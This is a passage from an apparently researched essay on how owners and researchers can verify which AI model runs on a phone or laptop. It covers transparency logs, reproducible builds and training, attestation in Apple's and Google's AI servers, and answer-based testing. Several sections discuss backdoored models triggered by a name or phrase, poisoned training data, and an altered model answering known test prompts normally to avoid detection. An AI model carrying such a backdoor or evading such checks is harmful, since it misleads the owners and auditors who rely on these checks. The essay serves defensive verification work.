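Model weights are not difficult to log. Google (2025) promoted Sigstore for AI models and explained that it records each signature in a public log that anyone can audit. Google could log Gemini Nano in the same way, listing a hash for each base model, adapter and hardware variant. Even a few hundred entries per release would be a small addition to a log that already holds well over a million.

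### Can an update still be covert?

davek argues that "full binary transparency makes covert distribution infeasible", and has secret legal orders in mind as well as intruders. There is a sound argument behind this. A vendor forced to target one customer would have to put the file in the log, where it would remain as evidence, or leave it out and risk that the customer checks. A gag order can stop a company from talking about a notice, but it can't remove an entry from other people's copies of the log.

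An attacker's risk of being caught depends on how many recipients check their apps against the log. Suppose one owner in 10,000 does so after every update. If the attacker sends an unlisted file to a million phones, about 100 owners will notice. If the attacker sends it to 50 phones, the chance that any of their owners checks is 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5%. Journalists and dissidents may be more careful than most people, which would raise the chance of detection. But a log that relies on volunteers is much better at exposing mass distribution than at exposing the targeted updates that critics of government orders worry about.

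If every phone automatically checked the log and refused unlisted files, an attacker would have to list the malicious file. Google's log format would make that entry difficult to recognise as suspicious. In Google's example, all 11 files of Google Play services share one package name and one version number. Phones with different languages or screens need different files, so one more hash under the same name would look like another ordinary variant. Researchers could collect files from many phones and look for logged hashes that match none of them, although a legitimate file for a rare phone model could also be missing from the collection. The witnesses' rule of one file per version can't work here unless Google also records which devices each file is for.

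An attacker can also send everyone the same file and have it act only on chosen devices, much as the ASUS attackers did. A log would correctly show that everyone had the same file. It would show the same for a model with a backdoor that responds only to a particular name or phrase. If SolarWinds' release process had logged its output automatically, customers might have found the malicious update properly listed.

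Google's explanation of the Pixel log is inconsistent about what owners can verify. Google promises that they can confirm that attackers have not interfered with the source code or the build process, but a few paragraphs later it acknowledges that the logged data "cannot attest to integrity of the build and release processes". The second statement is correct, because if the build is compromised, the log will list the compromised file.

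A log is still useful after a malicious update has gone to everyone. Once researchers find a backdoor in it, they can use the log to identify the affected versions, and the vendor can't deny having released them. This would be especially useful for model weights, because phones delete old versions within days. But the log stores only hashes, so researchers can examine an old version only if somebody kept a copy.

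Davek's claim therefore reasonably describes what a complete system could do to an attacker who needs secrecy. That system would have to log every file that affects behaviour, require witness signatures, and make the phone check for itself. Google's current logs meet none of these requirements fully, and no public documentation shows that they include Gemini Nano's weights at all.

### Apple's position

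davek also claims that no other consumer operating system has matched Android's level of binary transparency. The claim comes from a competitor with an interest in the comparison, so it needs checking against what Apple has published. Apple does run a transparency log, but Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system of servers, which handle AI requests that need larger models than a device can run. Apple has not described a similar public log for iOS or for the models on its devices. On the narrow question of device software, the claim seems to be right.

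Apple's server log is stricter than Google's Android logs in one important respect. Apple promised that its devices would send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). The device does this check itself, without the owner having to connect anything to a computer. Apple also lets researchers download the software behind each entry, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, whereas an entry in Google's app log gives them only a hash.

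davek dismisses logs for cloud services without logs for devices as "security theater", on the grounds that a compromised phone could divert its owner's requests to a different service. That is a real gap, but "theater" is unfair to a log that protects people whose phones have not been compromised, which is nearly everyone. The criticism also applies in part to Google. An iPhone owner has no public log in which to look up the on-device model, and an Android owner can look up the program that runs Gemini Nano but, as far as Google has disclosed, not the model itself.

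## Rebuilding software and models from source

A file's hash in a public log doesn't show researchers what the file does. If the program's source code is public, they can read that instead, provided they can confirm that the vendor built the released file from it. A reproducible build makes this possible because it turns the same source into a bit-for-bit identical file no matter who runs it, so outsiders can rebuild the program and compare their hash with the one in the log. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, aims to let several independent parties agree on whether someone tampered with a build.

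The SolarWinds attackers tampered with the build, so comparing the release with a clean rebuild would have exposed the attack. Outsiders could not have made that comparison, because the source was private. A rebuild would not have caught the malicious instruction in Amazon Q, because the public source contained it too.

### How a rebuild works

For each release, the developer publishes the source code and a description of the tools used to build the program, including their version numbers. To check the release, a person downloads both, builds the program and compares the result with the released file. They leave the signature out of the comparison because only the holder of the signing key can produce it.

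Most mismatches have innocent causes. *Reproducible builds verify our android app builds bit for bit*, by the privacy company Mullvad, names two common ones: build tools may write the current time or the build folder's path into the file. Another computer may also put files in a different order, and a newer compiler may translate the same code into different instructions. A developer who rebuilt grep, a common search program, got a file that differed from everyone else's because the build downloads translations from the internet.

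Programmers have written tools to track down these differences. One, diffoscope, unpacks two files and shows where they differ. Another, disorderfs, shuffles the order in which a computer lists files, so that developers notice if their build depends on that order.

### The dishonest compiler

Even a perfect match can mislead if someone has tampered with the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. It also detects when it is compiling a new version of itself, and copies the code that inserts the backdoor into that version. None of this malicious code appears in the source code of either program. Everyone who rebuilds the login program with this compiler gets the same backdoored file, so all their hashes match.

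David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, checks a suspect compiler using a second compiler with a separate history. A tester first uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting program will not be bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave the same way. The tester then uses this program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden backdoor and its build is reproducible, the second result should match the suspect compiler exactly. The method fails only if the second compiler contains a matching backdoor.

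Another approach is to start from a program small enough for people to inspect and build up to a modern compiler in stages. GNU Mes does this, but Reproducible Builds (2025) noted that its stages still include very old software, such as a 2001 version of the GCC compiler.

### How far reproducible builds have come

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has made reproducibility a condition of release. In May 2026 its release team announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages" (*bits from the release team*). Debian now stops new packages from moving towards the next release if a rebuilding service cannot reproduce them, and blocks existing packages that stop being reproducible. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that the service had by then reproduced over 98% of packages on every type of processor. The team can still make exceptions, and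 Debian (2026) recorded one in November for a package of compiler components.

Debian's developers used to build each package twice on their own test machines and compare the results. This showed whether a package could be reproduced, but it would not detect a break-in on the official build machines. The newer service tries to reproduce the files that Debian distributes, which Reproducible Builds called the only way the technique can reveal a compromised build system. Ordinary users also don't have to rebuild packages themselves, because one independent rebuilder can warn everyone.

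The check becomes harder as software ages. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the open-source app store F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They rebuilt 83%, and 94% of those still matched the originals exactly, so about 78% passed overall. Most failures occurred because a component the app needed was no longer available. An investigator who suspects an old version may therefore find that nobody can rebuild it.

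Python, the main language of AI tools, is much further behind. A study of 12,180 popular Python releases, which Reproducible Builds summarised in July 2026, used two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of the first tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the second's were identical to the published files. Most of the differences were harmless, and a program that recognises harmless differences could accept 60.2% of the first tool's rebuilds from equivalent source and 78.9% of the second's. But anyone relying on that program has to trust its judgement of which differences are harmless.

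### Signal on Android

The messaging app Signal has had the same difficulty. It publishes its source code, but most Android users get the finished app from Google Play and have to trust that it was built from that code. In *Reproducible Signal builds for Android*, moxie0 (2016) announced that users could check this by downloading the source of their version, building it in a ready-made environment and running a script to compare the result with the app from Google Play. The check initially excluded some voice-call components because Signal compiled them separately.

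Google Play has since complicated the comparison by assembling each app from several files to suit the user's phone. Signal therefore tells users to compare the main file, the one for their type of processor and the one for their screen. In *can device-specific binaries ever be considered meaningfully reproducible?*, Fay accepts that such apps are reproducible in theory but worries that there are too many combinations to check in practice.

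In 2025 Google Play also began adding information to some of the files that describe an app's languages and other resources. Signal's script then reported mismatches for genuine copies. Greyson Parrelli, a Signal developer, explained that the script could not ignore whole files, as it does with the signature, and would have to examine the differences more closely. He had hesitated to make this change because it would complicate a script that people could easily read.

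Signal made the change in *Update reproducible build script to handle acceptable resource differences*. The script now tolerates what the instructions call "extra harmless metadata added by the Play Store". In the same update, Signal removed the instructions' description of the script's code as short and easy to examine. Signal also runs the check automatically every day, so it should learn quickly if Google Play breaks it again.

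### Why the check is harder on iPhones

Apple encrypts App Store apps with FairPlay, a system meant to prevent piracy. According to Telegram's *Reproducible Builds for iOS and Android*, outsiders can access an app's code only on a jailbroken iPhone, one whose owner has bypassed Apple's restrictions. Few people would jailbreak a phone they rely on for security. Outsiders would also need a Mac with about 90 gigabytes of free space and at least an hour and a half to set up the build environment.

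Even then, the comparison is incomplete because Telegram's script skips the Apple Watch app, some files that the App Store processes, and several extensions that remain encrypted, such as the one that handles notifications. Telegram argues that Apple could let developers submit apps without this encryption and still sign them, and that this would let anyone check the code without weakening the phone's security. Threema, another messaging company, offers the check on Android but not on iPhones, and also cites Apple's restrictions.

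Outsiders couldn't rebuild the iPhone's operating system even without the encryption, because Apple keeps much of the system's source code private. Google doesn't publish the source code of Android's AICore either.

Rebuilding an app that comes with an AI model normally copies the finished weights into the app, along with its icons and sounds. If the result matches the released app, everyone received the weights in the public repository, but the match is no evidence of how the developer made them.

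### What counts as a model's source

A program's source is text that people wrote. The closest equivalent for a model includes the training data, the code that processes it, the settings, and the random seed, a number that software uses to generate the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Even with all of these, two people can train the model and get different weights.

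One reason is that computers round the results of their arithmetic. In the usual 64-bit format, a computer can store every whole number up to about 9 × 10^15, but around 10^16 it can store only even ones. The order of additions therefore matters:

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 10^16 − 10^16 = 0

In the second line, the exact value in brackets is −9,999,999,999,999,999. This is an odd number, so the computer rounds it to −10^16 and the 1 disappears.

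Models usually train with shorter number formats, in which the order of addition can change the result even for everyday numbers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, added 10.02, about 13.16 and 0.2 in two different orders. After rounding to 16 bits, one order gave 23.390625 and the other 23.375. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

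The order varies because AI chips split a long sum among thousands of units that work at the same time. Different chips split it differently, and some software adds the partial results in whatever order they arrive. NVIDIA warns that no routine in cuDNN, its neural network library, is guaranteed to give identical bits on different chip designs (*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, 2026). In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) also found that some of a language model's predicted words changed when they ran it on four chips instead of two. With 4-bit numbers, 18 times as many changed as with 16-bit numbers.

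A shared random seed does not remove these differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip each generate a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed.

### The cost of repeatable training

Training that gives the same weights every time on the same equipment is increasingly standard in industry, according to *DASH* (2026), because engineers can find faults more easily when they can repeat a run exactly. Outside auditors rarely have the same chips in the same arrangement as the vendor, so repeatability on the same equipment is not enough for them.

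| Approach | When the results stay identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard repeatable mode, measured in *DASH* | On repeat runs with the same set-up | Up to 37.9% less work per second |
| NVIDIA's Megatron Core, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | On repeat runs with the same set-up | 2% more time |
| CertiSum | Also with a different number or arrangement of chips, and between AMD and NVIDIA | 11.8–60.5% more time per step with larger inputs |
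| OPEN-1B | Also between NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times as long |

CertiSum avoids much of the slowdown by checking whether rounding could have affected a sum. With 4-bit numbers, rounding usually could not have affected it, so the chip's fast answer is exact and would be the same whatever the order of addition. CertiSum calculates the remaining sums exactly by a slower method. The evidence that AMD and NVIDIA chips produce identical results comes from runs of only 200 steps, so nobody has yet shown this for a complete training run.

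Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a complete model with 1.6 billion weights, using a library called RepOps, which performs every addition in a fixed order on all supported hardware. It published the training data, a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Training took 48 powerful NVIDIA chips nearly 28 days, which would be almost four years on a single chip, so few people could repeat all of it. Gensyn provides a tool for repeating individual steps on an ordinary computer and hopes that many volunteers will together cover the whole run.

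Checking only some of the training steps would give limited protection. If a trainer had tampered with ten steps and volunteers checked a random 1% of all steps, the volunteers would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the tampering. Someone can plant a backdoor with a small number of training examples, so the tampering could be limited to a few steps.

Donaghy and colleagues also call RepOps proprietary. If auditors can run the library but not read its source, they have to trust it much as a programmer trusts a compiler. The overhead also affected the quality of Gensyn's model, which was trained on a tenth as much data as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B. Gensyn's model averaged 25.4 across a set of tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

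Srivastava and colleagues proposed a way to settle disputes without repeating every step in public. The trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results, and records the direction of rounding wherever another chip might have rounded the other way. An auditor who follows those records on different hardware should get identical weights. If the weights differ, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and repeat this until they find the first disputed step. For a run as long as OPEN-1B's, this would take at most 17 comparisons, and a judge would have to repeat only the disputed step. The method worked across three types of NVIDIA chip, but the models had at most 117 million weights, far fewer than a phone's language model has.

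### What fully open models let outsiders redo

A few developers publish nearly everything about how they made a model. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, come with their training data and recipe as well as their weights. Outsiders can search the data for suspicious examples, or change it and train again to see the effect. According to Donaghy and colleagues, someone with enough computing power could use these materials to train a similar model, but not an identical one.

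*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt by outside researchers to rebuild models from DataDecide, a collection of smaller models from Ai2. The saved models did not include their training settings, so the researchers recovered these from Ai2's scripts. They reproduced the starting weights of two models exactly and matched the order of the training data, but the weights drifted from Ai2's during training. Two of the researchers' own runs of the smaller model differed from each other about as much as they differed from Ai2's original.

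That comparison is easier than checking for an exact match, but it is a weaker test. If a released model differed from the retrained models much more than they differ from each other, that would cast doubt on the developer's account of the training. But a small, deliberate change to the weights could go undetected if it fell within the normal variation between training runs.

### Checking only the last step

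Outsiders may be able to check part of a model's production without repeating the training. Before release, the developer compresses the original weights by storing each number less precisely, then converts the result into a format that suits the phone's chip. If the original weights are public, anyone could in principle repeat these steps and compare their file's hash with that of the file on the device.

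If the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and anyone who applies the same rule to the same weight gets the same answer. A real conversion has more settings, which the developer would have to publish along with the exact software version. Some methods also run the model on sample text to decide which weights need the most precision, so the developer would have to publish that text and make those calculations repeatable. That seems achievable, since *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers got bit-identical output from 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights. This initially slowed the model by about 61.5%, and other engineers later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

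Converting a model takes far less computing than training it, so one independent rebuilder could check every release, as Debian's service does for packages. This would work well for an app whose developer has converted a well-known open-weight model. If the hashes matched, users would know that the developer had not otherwise altered the weights. The check would be much harder if the developer had trained the model further during compression to recover lost accuracy, because outsiders would have to repeat that training too.

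Outsiders cannot run this check on the main models from Apple and Google, because those companies keep the original weights secret. Nobody can recover those weights from the file on the phone, because the conversion rounds them, and a stored value of 0.3 could have come from 0.34, 0.27 or any other number that rounds to it. A vendor could publish a hash of the secret weights, which would stop it from later claiming to have used different ones, but outsiders still could not perform the conversion.

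The vendor could instead let an auditor see the weights in confidence. Customers would then have to trust the auditor to be honest and the vendor to supply the same weights it used for the release. A hash published in advance would help confirm that the weights were the same. Cryptographic proofs could in theory show that a vendor did the calculation correctly without revealing the weights. In 2024, however, Srivastava and colleagues cited a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image model on 16 examples. Proving only the conversion should be much easier, because the proof would not have to cover training.

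### A faithful copy can still misbehave

Reproducing a model exactly shows where it came from, but also reproduces any harmful behaviour that came from the declared data. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove biases, but claim that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". This overstates what an auditor can know. OPEN-1B's data contains about 332 million documents, which would take a person more than 600 years to read at one minute each. Even then, the reader could not reliably predict what a model would learn from them. An attacker who had placed a few poisoned pages on the web before Gensyn's sources collected them could have planted a backdoor that every honest auditor would reproduce.

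Exact repetition is more useful once someone has noticed bad behaviour. If investigators repeat a run like OPEN-1B's and the behaviour does not come back, they can rule out chance differences between runs and find the first step where the published hash differs from their own.

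## Whether users can tell which model is running

Logs and rebuilds cover the model that a vendor released. To check the copy on their own device, an owner needs to know five things: which version the device reports, whether the file's hash matches a published one, whether the program has loaded that file, whether the adapters, filters and settings around it match too, and whether other people have the same set. A device can pass one check and fail the next, for example by reporting the right version while holding an altered file, or by holding the right file while running a different one.

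Apple's customers may not know whether an on-device model produced an answer. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a background program chooses between the local model and a larger one on Apple's servers without notifying the user. On macOS 15.4, proofreading stayed on the computer, while summarising a text used the servers. The researchers found no setting that would restrict Apple's AI features to local models.

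### An open-weight model on a laptop

Someone who runs one of Meta's Llama models in Ollama can see the claimed version in the name and tag, and can use the hashes that Ollama lists to check both the weights and the small files that come with them. Two people can find out whether they have the same model just by comparing hashes.

Confirming which weights the program is using is harder. A hash describes a file only at the moment someone computes it, so malicious software could replace the file before Ollama loads it, or alter the weights in memory afterwards. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes this gap in computers where the main processor checks a model and then copies it to the graphics processor that runs it. The two Intel researchers propose computing the hash on the graphics processor instead. Making the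 result hard to forge would also require a protected connection between the two processors, which they expected future Intel hardware to provide.

More frequent checks would narrow the gap, but each one takes time. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model. At that speed, a 4-gigabyte model would take around ten seconds, which is acceptable once a day but not before every answer.

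Anyone who uses an adapter has to record its hash as well as the base model's, and record that the two belong together. According to Spoczynski and Melara, existing attestation systems can't verify a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates while also letting someone check each component efficiently.

So the laptop's owner still has to trust the operating system and Ollama to load the right file. They can check this by running the same file in another program or on another computer and comparing the answers.

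### A census of Apple's models

Apple gives its customers much less information about which model is running. The most complete outside survey of its on-device models is the 2026 census by Agyemang and colleagues. They collected 1,137 artifacts, meaning files or folders that contain a model or part of one, from eight sources. Six were system images for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs. The other two were an old iPhone X and a jailbroken virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. The virtual iPhone supplied 463 of the artifacts. The total counts many models more than once because Apple ships the same file on several kinds of device.

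In 368 of the artifacts, the researchers could read learned weights without decrypting anything. The figure is approximate because their software examined only a small sample of each weight file. In 43 of the 281 files that the software classified as plain numbers, the sample contained only one repeated value, which is weak evidence of readable weights. The researchers also converted 155 compiled models into a format that standard tools can load and test. Readable weights make it easier for outsiders to check on Apple, while encryption would make the models harder to both copy and examine.

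The census makes it possible to apply the five checks to one of Apple's own models, the filter that sorts text messages. An iPhone's owner can see the iOS version, but Apple's published list of model versions covers only the language model. Many of Apple's other models contain an internal code unique to each build. These codes would work as precise version numbers if Apple published a list of them. Agyemang and colleagues instead reported them to Apple as a leak of internal information.

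Apple doesn't publish a hash for the filter either, but a specialist can compute one from a system image. The researchers did this for the Indian English version and found identical copies in the iPhone image, the iPad image and the virtual iPhone. Ordinary iPhone owners can't repeat the comparison on their own phones because iOS blocks access to its system files. Mac owners have more access, since the researchers could collect model files directly from a Mac's system folders.

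A matching hash for the filter's main file would not cover every component that affects its decisions. The US English version works on numbers rather than text, and the researchers could not find the component that converts text into numbers in any file they had collected. The Brazilian Portuguese version would not load on the virtual iPhone until a separate package of language data arrived. A change to the converter or the language data could alter how the phone sorts messages without changing the main file.

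Comparing model files across phones would prove little, because Apple has legitimate reasons to give people different files. The Indian and US English filters, for example, have different internal designs and weights. Files with identical weights can also have different hashes, as with three Apple TV models that differed from their iPhone counterparts only in the build code.

### A changed file on a jailbroken device

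The device itself may not notice if someone replaces the model file it loads. Agyemang and colleagues tested this on the virtual iPhone by changing 16 bytes in the weight file of a model that helps decide how to present suggestions. On seven of eight test inputs, the model switched from grouping events together to showing the most recent one, and on the eighth it was evenly split. In the code they inspected, nothing verified the weights before the device used them.

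That model's weight file was only 208 bytes, so the experiment is poor evidence of how small a change could redirect a language model with billions of weights. The researchers also loaded the altered model themselves and did not see any Apple feature use its output.

An ordinary iPhone would have blocked the change because its system models are on the sealed part of its storage. The researchers needed the jailbreak to write there, and a restart restored the original behaviour. They warn that an attacker who controlled the startup process could make such a change last. They assume that Apple's own deliveries can be trusted, so the study covers only tampering after a model has arrived.

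Apple's response does not settle how serious the missing check on weight files is, because Agyemang and colleagues never reported it to the company. They left it out because exploiting it requires full control of the device. They did file three reports, about a crash and two disclosures of internal information. Apple declined all three because the issues crossed no security boundary, and the researchers agreed.

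Checking a model's hash each time the device loads it would have caught every change the researchers made, and they thought the check would take little computation for files of this size. It would protect owners against tampering by anyone other than Apple. But if Apple itself sent an unusual model, the check would pass, and owners would not find out unless the device also displayed the hash and Apple published a list of hashes to compare it with.

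### What attestation proves

Someone who has taken over a device's software could make it display false hashes. Attestation addresses this with a separate, protected part of the hardware. The verifier, meaning whoever wants to know what the device is running, sends it a fresh random number. The protected hardware computes a hash of the software, called a measurement, and signs the hash and the number with a secret key that the rest of the device can't read. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved ones. The random number prevents the device from replaying an old answer.

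A check of the software on a device tells owners what it is running if they can request the check and the list of approved software is public. If only the vendor can request it and the list is secret, the same check informs the vendor instead.

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the second kind, designed to stop resellers and others from replacing a vendor's language model with an unauthorised one. The vendor hides a watermark in the model, a pattern that appears only when someone runs secret test inputs through its layers. While the model produces text, the protected part of the device regularly checks a few random layers for the pattern. If the pattern is missing, the device blocks the model or resets itself.

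Checking a few layers at a time keeps the delay short, and repeated rounds can catch what a single round misses. Suppose a model has 32 layers, someone has replaced one, and each round examines four at random. If a replaced layer always fails the check, a single round has an 87.5% chance (28/32) of missing it. The chance that 20 rounds all miss it is about 7% (0.875^20).

Such a system would protect a buyer from a dishonest reseller who had installed a harmful model. But it would also stop buyers from installing a model of their choice, and Zhang and colleagues count adding an adapter among the attacks it should block. Owners can't run the check themselves because the device encrypts the test inputs and watermark keys. A vendor could also send out an altered model with the proper watermark, and it would pass the check.

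Even an owner who could request proof of which model is installed on a device could not rely on ordinary attestation to show that the device's outputs came from that model. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that such attestation certifies the installed software but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards. An infected heart monitor could prove that it had the right model and then report a made-up diagnosis.

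In one system, protected hardware monitors the program as it runs and signs a proof that ties each result to the program, model and request that produced it. If anything interferes with the run, the hardware produces no proof. The verifier doesn't need to see private input such as a camera image. On a small development board, the system added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of just over a second.

That overhead is modest, but the board's processor is far simpler than a phone's. Kiri and colleagues also assume that the company supplying the model is honest, reasoning that it has nothing to gain by forging results because it can already choose the model. This assumption makes sense for a company that checks its own sensors, but phone owners need a way to check the vendor's choice of model.

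### Servers that prove their software to the phone

Apple and Google have put more effort into proving what software runs on their AI servers than on their customers' phones. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone checks the server's software and refuses any server whose software is not on Apple's public list. An outside company relays the request to hide the user's network address, and the system picks servers at random.

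This design makes it difficult to single out one customer, as Apple formally required. Apple also ruled out any way for staff to gain more access to a running server by loading extra software. It has announced no such requirements for iPhone updates, and the server that authorises them receives each phone's unique chip number.

In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that devices will still trust only server software it has approved, and that it will publish all of that software for inspection. The attestation relies on chips from at least two independent vendors for any hardware that could leak user data if tampered with.

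Outsiders can examine this system unusually closely. Apple lets researchers run its server software on their own Macs, though with demonstration models, so they can study how a server handles data but not how the model that answers customers behaves.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that Apple's servers behaved differently from its published code. The code includes a signature check on one of the tokens that show a device may use the service, but the servers accepted the token even when the researchers blanked out its signature. The check seems to be switched off. This did not allow unauthorised use of the service, because a second token was still required. However, reading a program's source may not be enough to predict what a server will do, since a setting can disable part of the program.

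Listed software can also contain ordinary flaws. Apple paid $150,000 for a report of one in Private Cloud Compute, according to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026).

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, originally required users to trust the company more. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), phones connected only to servers that could use a particular secret key, and Google's internal systems checked each server's attestation before allowing it to use that key. Google also published hashes of the server programs in a public ledger, but a phone that accepted the key was relying on Google's decision about which servers could use it.

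Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the system gave strong protection against a rogue employee, and that user data could leak to outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. Google could, for example, approve a modified server that copied the data elsewhere. The reviewers considered this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the requests. The review did not cover the phone apps that use the service.

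Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. In September 2026 it published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). Devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

| | AttestLLM | VECODI | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute (2025 version) |
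|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asks?** | The device's protected hardware, as the vendor programmed it | Anyone who relies on the result | The user's device | Google's internal systems |
| **What do they check?** | A watermark in the model | The program, the model and one complete run | The server's software | The server's software |
| **Who holds the secret keys?** | The vendor, with encrypted copies on the device | The device's protected hardware | A protected part of the server | Google's internal key store |
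| **What happens if the check fails?** | The device blocks the model or resets | The verifier rejects the result | The device does not send the request | The server cannot connect |

### Does this help if nobody can check the phone?

davek objected to logs that cover only servers because a compromised phone could divert its owner's requests. The same objection applies to attestation. On Apple devices, the phone's software checks the server's attestation, so someone who altered that software could make it skip the check. They might not need the server at all, because the phone already has the text in readable form.

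Google's plans would make users' privacy depend even more on the phone's software. Pogorelec reports that Private AI Compute will store users' information long term, encrypted with keys that only their own devices hold. A tampered phone could then expose that stored information as well as new requests.

Outsiders can check the device's software to some extent. Because Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, Dittmar and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the relevant programs on macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2. They confirmed that the programs followed Apple's published protocol, with some deviations in token handling. Their analysis applies only to the versions they examined and couldn't have detected a special version on someone else's device.

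The objection therefore holds for a compelled update aimed at one customer, which could bypass the server's protections entirely. It is much weaker when the attacker breaks into a data centre or works in one, because attestation still protects everyone whose phone hasn't been compromised. The server's proofs can't give the phone's owner any information about the model on the phone.

### Judging a model by its answers

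An owner who can't read the model's files can still check for changes by recording a known version's answers to a set of prompts, then repeating the prompts later and comparing the answers. Dittmar and colleagues did this with Apple's server model between December 2025 and early March 2026. They repeated selected requests, got the same results, and concluded that Apple had not replaced the model during their tests, although it had announced a new one in January.

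Answers can also distinguish one company's model from another's. The same researchers gave 31 moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley to models from Apple, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and the four models' answers differed on 14. The researchers took such differences as support for Apple's claim to have trained its own model. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because adapting another company's model would also change some of its answers.

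Test scores are a less reliable reference because they depend on how the tester asks the questions. When the researchers gave Apple's server model five worked examples before each question of a standard knowledge test, it scored noticeably below Apple's published results. When they asked it to reason step by step, its score was between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025. Someone who saw only the first score might have suspected that Apple was running a worse model than it had advertised.

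Smaller changes to a model take more prompts to detect. If each version always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a tester needs 29 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference when a tenth of the answers change, 299 when one in a hundred does, and about 3,000 when one in a thousand does. At five seconds per answer, a phone could answer 3,000 prompts in a little over four hours. Servers may not allow that many. Dittmar and colleagues could make about 1,000 requests with one of Apple's access tokens before it stopped working until the next day, and as few as 400 in a day could disable a token for a month or two.

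Many language models choose their words partly at random, so one different answer may not indicate a different model. The tester has to run each prompt repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears. If an update raised the share of "yes" answers to one question from 50% to 70%, the tester would need about 93 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Some developer tools can turn the randomness off, but rounding differences between chips may still change a few words.

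The tester also needs a reference they can trust. For an open-weight model, they can run a file whose hash they have checked. For a vendor's model, they usually have only the answers they saved from an earlier version, and comparing against those would not reveal tampering that was already present in that version. Owners could instead compare answers with each other. An app could run the same few hundred prompts on thousands of phones and flag any phone whose model gave different answers, without access to any model files. Whoever controlled the update could try to make the model answer familiar test prompts normally, so the prompts would need to change often.

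Such an app would probably detect a crude replacement. The 16-byte change on the virtual iPhone altered seven answers out of eight, so a single question would probably have exposed it. But if a model misbehaved only when a message mentioned one person's name, its answers to the app's prompts would match those from other users' models unless a prompt contained that name.

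## Consent, refusal and rollback in law

An owner who notices that a model has changed may want to know why, refuse the next version or get the old one back. The most relevant laws cover cookies, security patches and cars, and each gives the owner only part of what they may want.

### The dispute over Chrome's download

The privacy researcher Alexander Hanff started the 2026 dispute over Chrome's AI model with a post on 4 May, *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* (Hanff, 2026). He had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. No person used the keyboard or mouse. The next afternoon, the Mac's log of file changes, which Chrome cannot edit, recorded the browser creating a folder for the model. The 4-gigabyte weights file was in place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome's internal records gave the same version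 number.

This is good evidence that Chrome installed the model without anyone asking for it. Hanff also concluded that the download begins before users have any setting to refuse it, but his evidence for that is weaker. He found that one rollout switch controlled both the download and the settings page, so the two may have arrived together.

Hanff's main legal argument is based on the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the 2002 law behind cookie banners. Article 5(3) requires a user's consent before anyone stores information on their device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Hanff argues that a file of weights is stored information, that Chrome works without it, and that nobody in his test had requested anything that needed it.

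Google replied two days later. A spokesperson quoted in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) said the company had offered the model since 2024 and used it for scam detection, among other things. The spokesperson also pointed to the off switch that Google had been rolling out since February: "Once disabled the model will no longer download or update." Hanff answered that the law requires people to opt in, so letting them opt out is not enough.

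If Article 5(3) applies, he is right about that, and Google would need the exception for strictly necessary storage. It could argue that people who choose a browser expect protection from scams. But according to the same statement, Chrome removes the model when a computer runs low on resources, and the browser keeps working without it. That makes it hard to defend storing the model as strictly necessary.

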